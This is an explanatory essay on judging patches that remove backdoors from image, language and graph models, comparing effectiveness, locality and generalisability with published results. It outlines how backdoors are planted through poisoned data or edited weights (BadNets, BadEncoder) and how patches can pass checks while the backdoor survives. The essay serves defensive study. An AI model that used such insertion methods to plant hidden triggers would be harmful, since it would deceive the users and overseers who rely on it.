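# How to judge a backdoor patch by effectiveness, locality and generalisability

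## Backdoors, patches and the three goals

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels, a word, or a faint change spread over a whole image. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. A patch is a change to the trained model's parameters (the numbers set during training) that is meant to remove the backdoor.

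Whether a patch has worked depends on which inputs one checks. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) sets three goals, and a patch can meet one and miss another. Effectiveness means that the patched model correctly handles the triggered input that somebody reported. Locality means that it treats ordinary inputs as it did before the patch. Generalisability means that it correctly handles other inputs with the same trigger, including ones the defender has never seen.

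### A white square in the corner

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) illustrates a backdoor with a classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner. The target class, the label that the attacker wants every triggered input to receive, is 4. The classifier labels a picture of a 7 as 7 and a picture of a 5 as 5, but it labels either picture as 4 when the white square is added.

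Attackers usually produce such a model by poisoning its training data, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did in *BadNets*, one of the first published backdoor attacks. They copied a random share of the training images, added one or more bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies the label they wanted the trigger to produce. They then trained the network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture. The training reinforced both a rule linking the shape of a digit to its name and a rule linking the corner pixels to the attacker's label.

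Learning the second rule barely affected how well the network followed the first. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another when a single bright pixel was added. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, whose accuracy was 99.5%, and in some cases it was slightly lower. At most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the attacker's label. A user who checks the model on a validation set of clean pictures will accept it. The same method worked on road signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified about 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the normally trained network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and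 photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model nobody has tampered with. Wang and colleagues give two differences. The alteration in an adversarial example fits one image and fails on others, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on arbitrary images, and a backdoor requires prior interference with the model. The first difference does not always hold, since Gu and colleagues already knew of "universal" perturbations that fool a model on many images. The second is the one that matters for repair, because if someone put the behaviour into the parameters, there is at least something definite to remove.

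Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, list three ways to insert a backdoor: poisoning the data, slipping malicious code into the training process, and altering the model's weights directly. They also describe "clean-label" data poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to training images but leaves their labels correct. *BadNets* had already allowed for an attacker who sets the parameters by hand, and *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to do this by editing a trained network, with no poisoned data. It argues that no general method will remove every handcrafted change from a network, just as no tool can automatically find and remove every malicious fragment from compiled software. This is an argument by analogy, and it concerns defenders who have no evidence of a particular backdoor to work from. Liu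 and colleagues study a defender in a better position, who has already caught one triggered input.

### One provider, one client, two pictures

In their setting, a provider runs a large general-purpose model, h, as a cloud service. It is a feature extractor, which takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a feature vector h(x), a list of numbers that summarises the content, but no label. A client sends training images to the service, collects the vectors, and trains a small classifier f on them. The label for a new image x is then f∘h(x), the output of f when it receives h(x).

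If h has a backdoor, f inherits it, even if the client trains f on clean data. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) showed how an attacker can arrange this. They adjusted the parameters of a clean image encoder so that any image with the trigger produced a feature vector close to those of a few pictures from the target class, while clean images kept roughly their old vectors. A classifier built on this encoder then assigns triggered images to the target class. In one of their tests, the attack succeeded on 99% of triggered inputs to a traffic-sign classifier, although the attacker had changed only the encoder. The loss of clean accuracy stayed within 1% in most cases. Liu and colleagues use this attack as their default. They assign the repair to the provider because the distorted vectors come from h, and a client who retrains f doesn't change them.

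Now suppose the client notices a mistake: a picture of a truck, with a white square in the corner, that the classifier has called an aeroplane. The client could send the provider the picture and the wrong label. That would help little, because h does not process labels and the provider cannot see f. What the provider can use is a comparison. So the client sends a pair of inputs (x_b, x_r), which Liu and colleagues call a bug instance. It must satisfy three conditions, where y_b is the true class:

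- x_b and x_r both belong to the class y_b;
- the classifier gets x_b wrong, so f∘h(x_b) ≠ y_b;
- the classifier gets x_r right, so f∘h(x_r) = y_b.

Here x_b is the reported input, the truck with the square, and x_r is the reference input, another truck that the classifier recognises. The provider learns from the pair that the two inputs should have similar vectors but do not, and the vector of x_r is an example of where the vector of x_b should lie.

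The defender thus has one reported input with its reference, the parameters of h, and a set of clean inputs, which need no labels. The defender does not know how the attacker inserted the backdoor and does not have the trigger, so it has to estimate the trigger from x_b by finding the pixels or words that contribute most to the gap between h(x_b) and h(x_r). This reconstructed trigger may or may not resemble the original.

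The assumption that some clean data is available can require a lot of it. In their main tests on image models, Liu and colleagues used 50,000 clean images. For the extractors pre-trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, that is as many as the whole training set contains. For CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, it is only 0.0125% of the training data. Abad and colleagues observe that clean data of some kind is a standard assumption in the field. Another assumption is that the client is honest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could send a doctored report to disrupt the patching, and they leave that problem open.

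### The goals in symbols

Write h′ for the extractor after the patch, t for the trigger, and x ⊕ t for the input x with the trigger placed on it. The sign ≈ means that two feature vectors are similar. Liu and colleagues then define the goals as follows:

- Effectiveness: h′(x_b) ≈ h′(x_r).
- Locality: h′(x) ≈ h(x) for any clean input x other than x_b.
- Generalisability: h′(x ⊕ t) ≈ h′(x) for any clean input x.

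The first condition is that the reported truck, x_b, should get its true label, y_b. Because the patch can shift the vectors, the client may have to retrain the classifier on vectors from h′. The condition is then f′∘h′(x_b) = y_b, where f′ is the retrained classifier.

Locality means that the new extractor behaves like the old one, whether or not the old behaviour was right. If the classifier used to confuse cats with dogs, a perfectly local patch keeps the confusion. Generalisability means that adding the trigger to any picture makes no difference to the new extractor's output.

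None of the three conditions is worth much alone. An extractor that returned the same vector for every image would satisfy the first and third exactly, but it would be useless. The original, unpatched extractor satisfies the second exactly and still has the backdoor. If h′(x ⊕ t) is close to h′(x), and h′(x) is close to h(x), then the patched extractor returns roughly the same vector for a triggered image as the original did for the clean version, which is what removing a backdoor should mean. Liu and colleagues turn each condition into a loss term and look for parameters that minimise a weighted sum of the three.

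Correcting x_b alone can leave the backdoor in place. The crudest repair is a lookup table that intercepts one known bad input and substitutes the right answer. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, say that practitioners use such tables as a workaround, but object that they fail on a different view of the same object. The failure is worse against a backdoor, because the attacker can put the same white square on another picture. The table still passes on effectiveness and locality, since it fixes the reported truck and disturbs nothing else. An update to the parameters can fail in the same way if it teaches the model about one truck and nothing about the square. Language models have the same problem. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, point out that a hidden trigger can go on eliciting unsafe responses in other contexts after the developer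 has corrected the reported prompt.

Generalisability is defined in terms of the trigger t, so it does not apply to mistakes that a classifier makes without an attacker's help. If the client's truck was merely blurred and badly lit, there is no trigger to place on another picture, and the expression x ⊕ t has no meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore apply only effectiveness and locality to an ordinary misclassification. Their method still treats every report as a backdoor and reconstructs a "trigger" even when none exists. In their test with an ordinary mistake, the patch corrected the reported input, and clean accuracy was 76.29%, against 76.46% before patching. They left the entries for triggered inputs blank. Adversarial examples are an intermediate case. Liu and colleagues suggest that generalisability could mean covering everything the same attack generates, or every perturbation up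 to the same size, but they do not choose between the two definitions.

Each goal has its own measurement:

- For effectiveness, Liu and colleagues record whether the client's classifier now labels x_b correctly, a plain yes or no.
- For locality they compare clean accuracy, the share of test inputs without a trigger that the classifier gets right, before and after the patch.
- For generalisability they need two figures. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, drawn from classes other than the target class, that the classifier assigns to the target class. Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered test inputs that receive their true label. A low attack success rate can go together with low triggered accuracy, so neither figure can stand in for the other.

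### Where the three goals come from

The scheme has a history outside security. Sinitsin and colleagues wanted to correct a single mistake in a trained network without retraining it, and they set three requirements for any editing procedure. Reliability meant that the edit must produce the desired output. Locality meant that it should change as few predictions as possible on a control set of unrelated inputs. The third requirement was efficiency in time and memory. Their list had no goal for related inputs, although their objection to lookup tables shows that they had the problem in mind.

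Their experiments illustrate why locality needed a name. They started from an image classifier with a test error of 6.3% and forced it, one image at a time, to accept a randomly chosen new label. With plain gradient descent, each edit shifted the error over the entire test set by 3.8 percentage points on average, which is a lot for relabelling one image. A better update rule, confined to one part of the network, reduced the shift to 1.77 points. Training the network in advance to tolerate edits reduced it to 0.86.

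In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) set a similar task for language models, to replace a chosen set of facts and keep the rest. When they trained a model on the new facts alone, it learned them well, but its accuracy on the other facts fell almost to zero. To prevent this, they limited how far the parameters could move. They also worded the test questions differently from the training questions. For example, a model that had learned a new continent for the Della Pia Glacier from one phrasing had to give it in answer to another. The test therefore already measured some generalisation, though they did not list it as a separate goal.

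The third goal became explicit soon afterwards, when De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, asked for "consistency" across paraphrases of a question. They also criticised how earlier work checked for side effects. A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, some for the better and some for the worse, so they separately measured how many of the original predictions were unchanged. The same criticism applies to backdoor patches, because Liu and colleagues define locality as unchanged behaviour but measure it by clean accuracy, which is a looser test.

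Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, then put the three goals side by side as reliability, locality and generality. Knowledge-editing research still uses that set. *UniEdit* (2025) adopts it unchanged, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the content but replaces "locality" with "specificity". The names have never been stable:

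| Work | Reported case corrected | Other behaviour unchanged | Related cases corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinitsin and colleagues | reliability | locality | no such goal |
| De Cao and colleagues | reliability | reliability (one term for both) | consistency |
| Mitchell and colleagues | reliability | locality | generality |
| Liu and colleagues | effectiveness | locality | generalisability |

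De Cao and colleagues use "generality" in a different sense, to mean that an editing method should work on models nobody has specially prepared for it.

*Mudjacking* cites both 2020 papers as earlier work on patching but does not cite Mitchell and colleagues, so the match between their "generality" and its "generalisability" may be a coincidence. The two ideas are also only partly alike. In knowledge editing, the related cases are rewordings of one question, such as who is prime minister, and they all have the same answer. Triggered inputs have only the trigger in common, and the picture under the white square may be a truck, a cat or a ship, each with its own correct label. If the corrected example were a truck, an edit that spread its label to every related case would make the model label all triggered pictures as trucks. The backdoor would remain, with truck as its new target class. A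 backdoor patch has to make the model ignore the trigger and use the rest of the picture again, which is arguably harder to learn from a single example.

### Two meanings of "effectiveness"

Most papers on backdoor defence use "effective" in a broader sense than Liu and colleagues do. They add the trigger to a whole test set, apply the defence, and call it effective if the attack success rate falls. Abad and colleagues also use the word this way in their experiments, where they call a defence "not effective" if it preserves clean accuracy but leaves attack success high. This usage is understandable, since papers report attack success more often than any other metric. Abad and colleagues found it reported for about 65% of the defences they surveyed at AI conferences and about 80% at security conferences. They also criticise the literature for naming metrics inconsistently.

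A defence can succeed in one of the two senses and fail in the other. Before any repair, the attack in Liu and colleagues' main comparison succeeded on 99.82% of triggered test images. Fine-Pruning, an older defence that deletes inactive parts of a network and retrains what is left, cut that to 6.65%. This is a clear success in the broad sense, but the network still misclassified the picture that the client had reported. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reported pair corrected that error, but the attack still worked on 40.57% of triggered images.

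*BadEncoder* uses "effectiveness" in a third sense, the success of the attack. An attack meets the paper's "effectiveness goal" when the classifier assigns inputs containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Gong co-wrote both this paper and *Mudjacking*, where the word refers to the success of the repair.

From here on, effectiveness means only that the client's classifier gives the reported input its correct label after the patch. A fall in attack success over a test set counts as evidence about generalisability, whatever the original paper calls it.

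## Effectiveness: correcting the triggered input that was reported

Liu and colleagues measure effectiveness by "correct prediction" (CP). They record a tick if the client's retrained classifier gives the reported input x_b its true label, and a cross otherwise.

Liu and colleagues simulate client reports by picking x_b at random from the triggered test images that the classifier gets wrong, and x_r from the test images that it gets right. Each tick or cross is therefore based on one image. A cross can mean that the patched classifier still assigns the image to the target class or that it now assigns it to another wrong class. The error can also be unrelated to the trigger, because the classifier in their main comparison gets about a quarter of clean images wrong. Even if a patch cancelled the trigger completely, the classifier might still get x_b wrong because it would have misclassified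 the image without the square too.

### Fine-tuning on one pair

The simplest patch trains the extractor on the client's pair and nothing else. Its loss is

L_e = −sim(h′(x_b), h′(x_r)),

where sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The loss reaches its minimum, −1, when the directions coincide. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of the backdoored extractor and changes them step by step to lower L_e. Once the truck with the white square has almost the same vector as the truck that the classifier recognises, a classifier trained on these vectors will almost certainly give both the same label.

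Many changes to the parameters would lower this loss. The extractor might stop responding to the square, which is the repair the provider wants. It might instead respond so strongly to some detail of this truck that the detail outweighs the square, and the square would still trigger the backdoor on other pictures. The vector of x_r might also move towards that of x_b, since the loss depends only on the distance between them. Liu and colleagues guard against this last possibility in their method by adding x_r to the clean inputs whose vectors should stay the same, but plain fine-tuning has no such term.

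If a model classifies the reported picture correctly after being fine-tuned on it, that is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a model is expected to get its training examples right. The same caution applies to language models, where Gao and colleagues include fine-tuning on a single reported prompt among their baselines.

### Ticks with a working backdoor, and a cross without one

Liu and colleagues compared six patches to the feature extractor. They used the BadEncoder attack on an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR10. The client's classifier was for STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

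Two of the patches fine-tune the model while limiting how far its parameters may move, as Zhu and colleagues had done against forgetting. One limits the overall distance between the old and new parameters (the ℓ2 norm), the other the largest change to any single parameter (the ℓ∞ norm), and both set the limit at 0.01. "Unlearning" originally defended classifiers by training them away from the attacker's label. Liu and colleagues adapted it to extractors by using the similarity of x_b and x_r as its loss, so it too learns from the reported pair. Fine-Pruning removes half of the channels (groups of units in the network) that are inactive on x_r, then retrains the rest on the pre-training data for 50 epochs, without ever training on x_b.

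| Patch | x_b correct | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | 76.46 | 99.82 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 69.61 | 40.57 | 32.50 |
| Fine-tuning, ℓ2 limit | yes | 72.05 | 55.90 | 24.31 |
| Fine-tuning, ℓ∞ limit | yes | 70.04 | 41.79 | 30.61 |
| Unlearning | yes | 70.02 | 34.57 | 32.12 |
| Fine-Pruning | no | 71.92 | 6.65 | 61.97 |
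| Full method of Liu and colleagues | yes | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 |

The four patches that learn only from the pair all correct x_b. They also weaken the backdoor on other images, but the attack still succeeds on between 34.57% and 55.90% of triggered images, so an attacker who can try several pictures will soon find one that works. The full method also corrects x_b, and its attack success rate is 2.39%. Patches to the client's classifier alone corrected x_b in every variant that Liu and colleagues tried, but did much worse than the full method on other triggered images.

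Fine-Pruning's cross is consistent with its low attack success rate. After Fine-Pruning, 38% of triggered images still receive a wrong label, whether or not it is the attacker's target. The method does not train on x_b, so there was no particular reason for x_b to be among the images labelled correctly.

So neither result implies the other. One picture is enough to show this, because a single counterexample disproves an implication, but it is far too little to estimate how often each patch corrects a reported input. A provider has to test the client's truck picture to confirm a promised fix, and other triggered pictures to find out whether the backdoor is still there.

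### When no attacker caused the error

A tick does not confirm that there was a backdoor, because Liu and colleagues also got one for correcting the ordinary misclassification described in the previous section.

Their procedure always labels some pixels as the trigger, even if nobody tampered with the picture. It scores the pixels of x_b, sorts the scores into two clusters, and takes the cluster with the higher average as the trigger. The method then trains the extractor to ignore those pixels wherever it pastes them. That did little harm in this test, but this was a single test that used only one picture.

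A provider that sees only the report may not be able to tell the two cases apart. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI failures, notes that different causes can look similar from outside and recommends keeping "no attack" on the list of possible causes, alongside backdoors and poisoned data. A sensible check before patching is to paste the reconstructed trigger onto other clean pictures and see whether the classifier assigns them to the same wrong class. If it doesn't, the error may have been ordinary, or the reconstruction may have missed the trigger. A successful correction would look the same in either case. It also wouldn't show whether the same extractor contains a backdoor that no client has reported yet.

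### What a guarantee covers

Some repair methods come with a proof. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called ProRepair, which works on ordinary classifiers and starts from a list of properties. Each property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The set is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. The guarantee is "point-wise" if the two bounds are equal for every pixel, so that the box contains only one picture, and "region-wise" if the box contains infinitely many.

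For a backdoor, Ma and colleagues use only points, so each set is one triggered picture, and the condition is that its true label scores at least as high as every other label. ProRepair splits the network into an early part, which extracts features, and a late part, which turns them into a label. It leaves the late part unchanged and searches for a small box of feature vectors that the late part all labels correctly. It then trains the early part until the picture's features are within a set distance of the box's centre, because a theorem guarantees that any feature vector within that distance gets the right label. The algorithm returns a model only if every picture on the list satisfies its condition, and otherwise reports failure.

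For a single picture, though, anyone can check the result by running the model. A point-wise guarantee means only that any model the method returns will pass this check for every picture on the list.

The backdoor experiments show that correcting the reported inputs can fall far short of removing the backdoor. Ma and colleagues added the trigger to every image in a test set, set aside 1,000 for repair and kept the rest for testing. From the 1,000, they chose 50 that the model got wrong. They did this for two types of network, four datasets and three attacks, and ProRepair corrected all 50 images in each of the 24 settings. The repaired models correctly classified between 29.46% and 98.44% of the held-out triggered images, compared with between 0.5% and 12.4% before the repair. The highest figure comes from a road-sign classifier with a small white square as the trigger, and the lowest from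 a 100-class classifier with a faint random pattern blended into the whole image. The 100-class classifier still got 69.04% of clean images right, so the difficulty of the task explains only part of the shortfall.

Two older provable methods also corrected every input on the list but did worse on held-out triggered images. PRDNN corrected all 50 images of house numbers in one setting, but accuracy on the held-out triggered images rose only from 6.4% to 6.84%. With APRNN, that accuracy fell as low as 2.11% in a different setting. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because both methods keep the pattern of active and inactive units fixed during the repair, while other research has found that backdoors show up as unusually high activity in certain units.

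A method with no guarantee can do better on the held-out images. In one test on CIFAR10, I-REPAIR corrected only 39 of the 50 listed images but got 57.02% of the held-out ones right. PRDNN and APRNN corrected all 50 but got only 36.58% and 30.20% of the held-out images right, respectively. The comparison is not quite even because I-REPAIR had some extra clean data, but it does show that correcting more of the listed images need not mean a better repair.

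REASSURE is the extreme case, because it builds a separate small patch network for each listed input. Ma and colleagues could not run it on the large backdoored models, so they tested it on images of digits corrupted by fog, blur and other effects. It corrected all the listed images and did not change clean accuracy, but average accuracy on other corrupted images rose only from 75.26% to 75.39%. They compare it to a lookup table. REASSURE comes with a proof, but it is still the crude kind of repair that Sinitsin and colleagues had objected to.

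The same gap appears in work on text classifiers. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired errors caused by small adversarial changes in wording. Fine-tuning a full layer corrected 100% of the repair set, but of all the methods they compared, it generalised worst to unseen attacks.

### Why a larger region does not settle it

A region-wise guarantee covers more than a list of points, and testing cannot replace it. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) built a small network with two inputs and edited it to remove a particular behaviour. They found no sign of the behaviour at 40,401 grid points or on 300 random inputs. A solver, which reasons about every point in the region at once, then found an input where the behaviour survived, inside a band 0.0006 wide. Uddin and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of test points, some edited network passes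 on all of them and keeps the behaviour somewhere in between. The proof also covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, as long as they follow a fixed rule and cannot see inside the network, but it does not cover random testing.

No convenient region of inputs contains the various pictures that carry the white square. A box around the reported truck photograph contains slightly brighter and darker versions of it, but a photograph of another truck with the same square differs in nearly every pixel and lies far outside the box. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has a similar limit with adversarial examples. Its guarantee holds within a set distance of each repaired input, and beyond that the tool chooses a patch by a rule of thumb.

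A solver also needs an exact statement of what the model should do. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harms may not allow one, and their own proofs concern small networks. Nobody can write a formula that describes every photograph of a truck, so a solver cannot prove that all of them keep their label when the square is added. Experiments are still needed to find out whether a patch works on other triggered pictures.

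### How little one success shows

How many reported inputs would a provider have to correct before trusting the method? Suppose it takes n independent reports, patches the model for each, and succeeds every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small clinical trials in which no patient has had the adverse event. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30.

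| Reports corrected, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Thirty successes out of thirty are thus compatible with a method that fails on nearly one report in ten. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 successes with no failures, a figure that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also gives for safety tests of AI models. The usual textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, is unsuitable here because its width is zero when there are no failures, which wrongly implies that the method never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using that interval for small samples and considers two alternatives, the Wilson interval and the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. The formula above is the one-sided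 version of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

A single tick excludes only failure rates above 95%. Fine-Pruning's single cross is likewise compatible with a method that corrects 95 in 100 reported inputs. The full method of Liu and colleagues has a tick in each of the dozen or so combinations of attack and dataset in their main results. If these were independent draws from one population, they would exclude failure rates above about a fifth, but they don't quite meet that condition because the attacks and datasets differ.

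The formula also bounds only the failure rate for cases like those in the sample. Correcting 300 reported inputs, each used in its own repair, would show only that the method reliably corrects reported inputs. In the ProRepair experiments, the repaired model got all 50 listed images right, which gives a bound of 5.8% under the formula, but in the worst setting it got 70.54% of the held-out triggered images wrong. ProRepair had kept training until all 50 were correct, so they were no longer a random sample. To bound how often the trigger still causes errors, the provider has to draw a fresh sample of triggered images that were not used to make the patch.

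## Triggered inputs after the patch: attack success and correct answers

Suppose the provider draws such a sample. It takes test images whose true labels it knows, leaves out those from the target class, and pastes the trigger onto the rest. The patched classifier gives each image one label, which is the target class, the true class or some other wrong class. Three shares therefore account for all the images:

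attack success rate + triggered accuracy + other-class error = 100%.

Other-class error is the share of triggered images labelled as neither the true class nor the target class. Liu and colleagues do not list it, but it is what remains after subtracting the attack success rate and the share of correct answers, which they do list, from 100%. For the backdoored model in their main comparison, attack success is 99.82%, correct answers are 0.10% and other-class error is 0.08%. A repair therefore has to move nearly every triggered image out of the target class. The provider can see from the attack success rate how many have left, but not whether they now have the right label.

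The sum works only if the sample contains no images from the target class. If the target is aeroplane, the correct label for an aeroplane with the white square is also the attacker's label, so the image would count as both a successful attack and a correct answer. In a test set with ten classes of equal size, a flawless classifier would have an attack success rate of 10%. Liu and colleagues leave these images out, as does *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data that measures attack success on the 9,000 CIFAR10 test images outside the target class.

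### Patching only the client's classifier

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a client could manage without the provider, by repairing its own classifier f and leaving the extractor h as it was. They tried four methods:

- Plain fine-tuning trains f on a single example, the reported picture x_b with its true label.
- Fine-tuning with the training set adds x_b to the client's own labelled images, of which STL10 has 5,000, and trains f on all of them.
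- AI-Lancet compares x_b with the correctly classified x_r to locate the neurons behind the error, then alters those neurons without further training.
- BEAGLE pastes the trigger onto clean training images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes f on the result.

BEAGLE normally reconstructs the trigger from several misclassified inputs. Since the client has only one, Liu and colleagues supplied either the trigger that their own method had reconstructed or the real one, which a client would not have. All the patches in this table corrected x_b:

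| Patch | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Other-class error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.86 | 0.00 | 11.11 | 88.89 |
| Fine-tuning with the training set | 76.54 | 0.44 | 11.14 | 88.42 |
| AI-Lancet | 74.54 | 0.82 | 11.31 | 87.87 |
| BEAGLE, reconstructed trigger | 76.34 | 5.22 | 54.33 | 40.45 |
| BEAGLE, real trigger | 76.31 | 3.47 | 58.91 | 37.62 |
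| Full method, applied to the extractor | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 | 24.23 |

Fine-tuning with the training set would pass any evaluation that leaves out accuracy on triggered images. It corrects the reported image, raises clean accuracy slightly above the 76.46% measured before the patch, and reduces attack success from 99.82% to 0.44%, which is lower than the full method achieves. Yet the classifier still misclassifies 88.86% of triggered images, nearly always with a label other than the attacker's. Plain fine-tuning has the lowest attack success rate in the table, 0.00%, but it also ruins the classifier for ordinary use.

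Plain fine-tuning scored exactly 11.11% and put no image in the target class, which suggests that the model gave every image the same non-target label. STL10's test set has 8,000 photographs in ten equal classes, so 7,200 lie outside the target class, 800 from each of the other nine. A classifier that gave all 7,200 the same non-target label would label 800 correctly, or 11.11%. Fine-tuning with the training set got about 802 right.

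Liu and colleagues say only that the triggered inputs still receive wrong, non-target labels. Judging by the numbers, the patch seems to have sent nearly all of them to one new class, probably the class of x_b. A classifier that scattered the images at random over the nine non-target classes would also label one ninth of them correctly on average, although the number correct would typically differ from 800 by about 27. A confusion matrix, which counts the labels given to the images of each true class, would show which happened.

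A likely mechanism is that the BadEncoder attack makes the vectors h(x ⊕ t) form a tight cluster near those of the target class, whatever x is, and f receives only the vector. If the vectors in the cluster were identical, f would have to give them all the same label, so no change to f could get more than one ninth of them right. Training f to label the reported picture a truck would relabel the whole cluster from aeroplane to truck. Real aeroplanes apparently keep their label, since clean accuracy hardly changes when the client's training images are included.

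If that is what happened, the backdoor still works and its target class is now truck. The attack success rate doesn't show this because it counts only images labelled aeroplane. A client can check by counting how many triggered images get each label. If most get the same wrong label, the patch has probably changed the backdoor's target instead of removing the backdoor.

With BEAGLE, f classifies more than half of the triggered images correctly, so the vectors in the cluster must differ slightly and retain some information about the picture under the square. A classifier can learn to use that information if it trains on many correctly labelled triggered images. Even with the real trigger, BEAGLE stays 14 percentage points below the full method, which repairs the vectors themselves.

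### Moving inputs off the target class without restoring them

The same pattern appears in graph neural networks, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*. These models classify the nodes of a network (papers in a citation network, for example) from their own features and those of their neighbours. The attacker attaches one or more extra nodes to the node under attack as a trigger. One existing defence, RIGBD, looks for attacked nodes in the training data and trains the model to give them a lower probability of the target class.

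To test this defence at its best, Liu, Huang and colleagues gave it the exact set of training nodes that the attacker had altered. On Cora, a citation network with seven classes, two of the attacks had succeeded on every triggered node. The defence cut both success rates to 0%, but the model then gave only 15.86% of the attacked nodes the label it would have given them before the attack. This recovery rate is measured against the model's earlier prediction rather than the true label, so it differs slightly from triggered accuracy.

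They also derive the recovery rate that such a defence should expect. Each training step lowers the score of the target class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. The class that was in second place therefore tends to win. Nothing in the training makes the true class the runner-up, because the attacker had poisoned the labels of these nodes from the start. The derivation assumes that the trigger dominates the node's features, that the true labels are evenly distributed, and that the training pushes nodes evenly towards all the non-target classes. The expected recovery rate is then

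(1 − ρ)/(K − 1),

where K is the number of classes and ρ is the share of attacked nodes that the model had already placed in the target class before the attack. For Cora this is at most one sixth, or 16.7%, close to the measured 15.86%. For ten classes and ρ = 0 it is one ninth, the same figure as for plain fine-tuning on STL10.

If the classes are about equal in size, a repair that has recovered nothing should therefore have a triggered accuracy of roughly 1/(K − 1), whether it relabelled a whole cluster or only pushed inputs away from the target class. This assumes that the trigger dominates, which is not always true. The same defence restored 53.13% of the labels against SBA, an older attack that had succeeded on only 52.03% of Cora's triggered nodes, presumably because a weak trigger leaves more of the node's own features for the model to use.

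Liu, Huang and colleagues propose SimGuard, a defence that finds and removes trigger nodes. On Cora, it restored the earlier label of every attacked node under all four attacks, but three of the attacks still had a success rate of 5.78%. By attack success alone, SimGuard looks worse than the defence that restored one label in six. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to ordinary mistakes, since even a clean model places a few nodes in the target class. Removing a trigger is easier in a graph than in a photograph, where the white square has replaced the pixels underneath.

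### What a complete repair would score

Ordinary mistakes limit how low the attack success rate can fall, and this limit is highest when there are only two classes. When a two-class classifier gets a non-target input wrong, the only label it can give is the target class. Other-class error is therefore zero, and the attack success rate equals the error rate on triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues used two such classifiers, one for the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and one for hate speech (HSOL), to test language models they had patched under each of two attacks, NeuBA and POR.

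| Attack | Classifier | Error on clean inputs after the patch (%) | Attack success rate after the patch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuBA | SST-2 | 20.32 | 24.34 |
| NeuBA | HSOL | 18.72 | 18.28 |
| POR | SST-2 | 18.18 | 17.49 |
| POR | HSOL | 17.22 | 17.07 |

An attack success rate of 17% can be consistent with a successful patch, even though the rate for photographs is 2.39%, because these classifiers get about a fifth of ordinary inputs wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier built on a clean language model would do much the same. A rate far below the ordinary error rate would be a warning sign, because it would suggest that the trigger now pushes inputs towards the other label. The attack success rate is within a percentage point of the ordinary error rate in three of the four rows. For NeuBA on SST-2 it is four points higher, which could mean that some of the backdoor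 remains or that reviews from the non-target class are harder to classify.

One of their pre-patch figures is probably a misprint. For POR on SST-2, they report an attack success rate of 67.66% and a triggered accuracy of 12.34%. These add up to 80%, but with two classes they should add up to 100%. An attack success rate of 87.66% would fit.

The floor is lower with more classes because ordinary errors are spread over more of them. After the full method, the STL10 classifier gets 23.41% of clean images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.6% of non-target images would be classified as the target class without any trigger. The measured attack success rate, 2.39%, is already at that level, so a better patch may not be able to lower it further. For Fine-Pruning, the same estimate gives a floor of 3.1%, and the attack success rate of 6.65% is about twice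 that. These estimates are rough because real errors are seldom spread evenly. For example, classifiers confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships.

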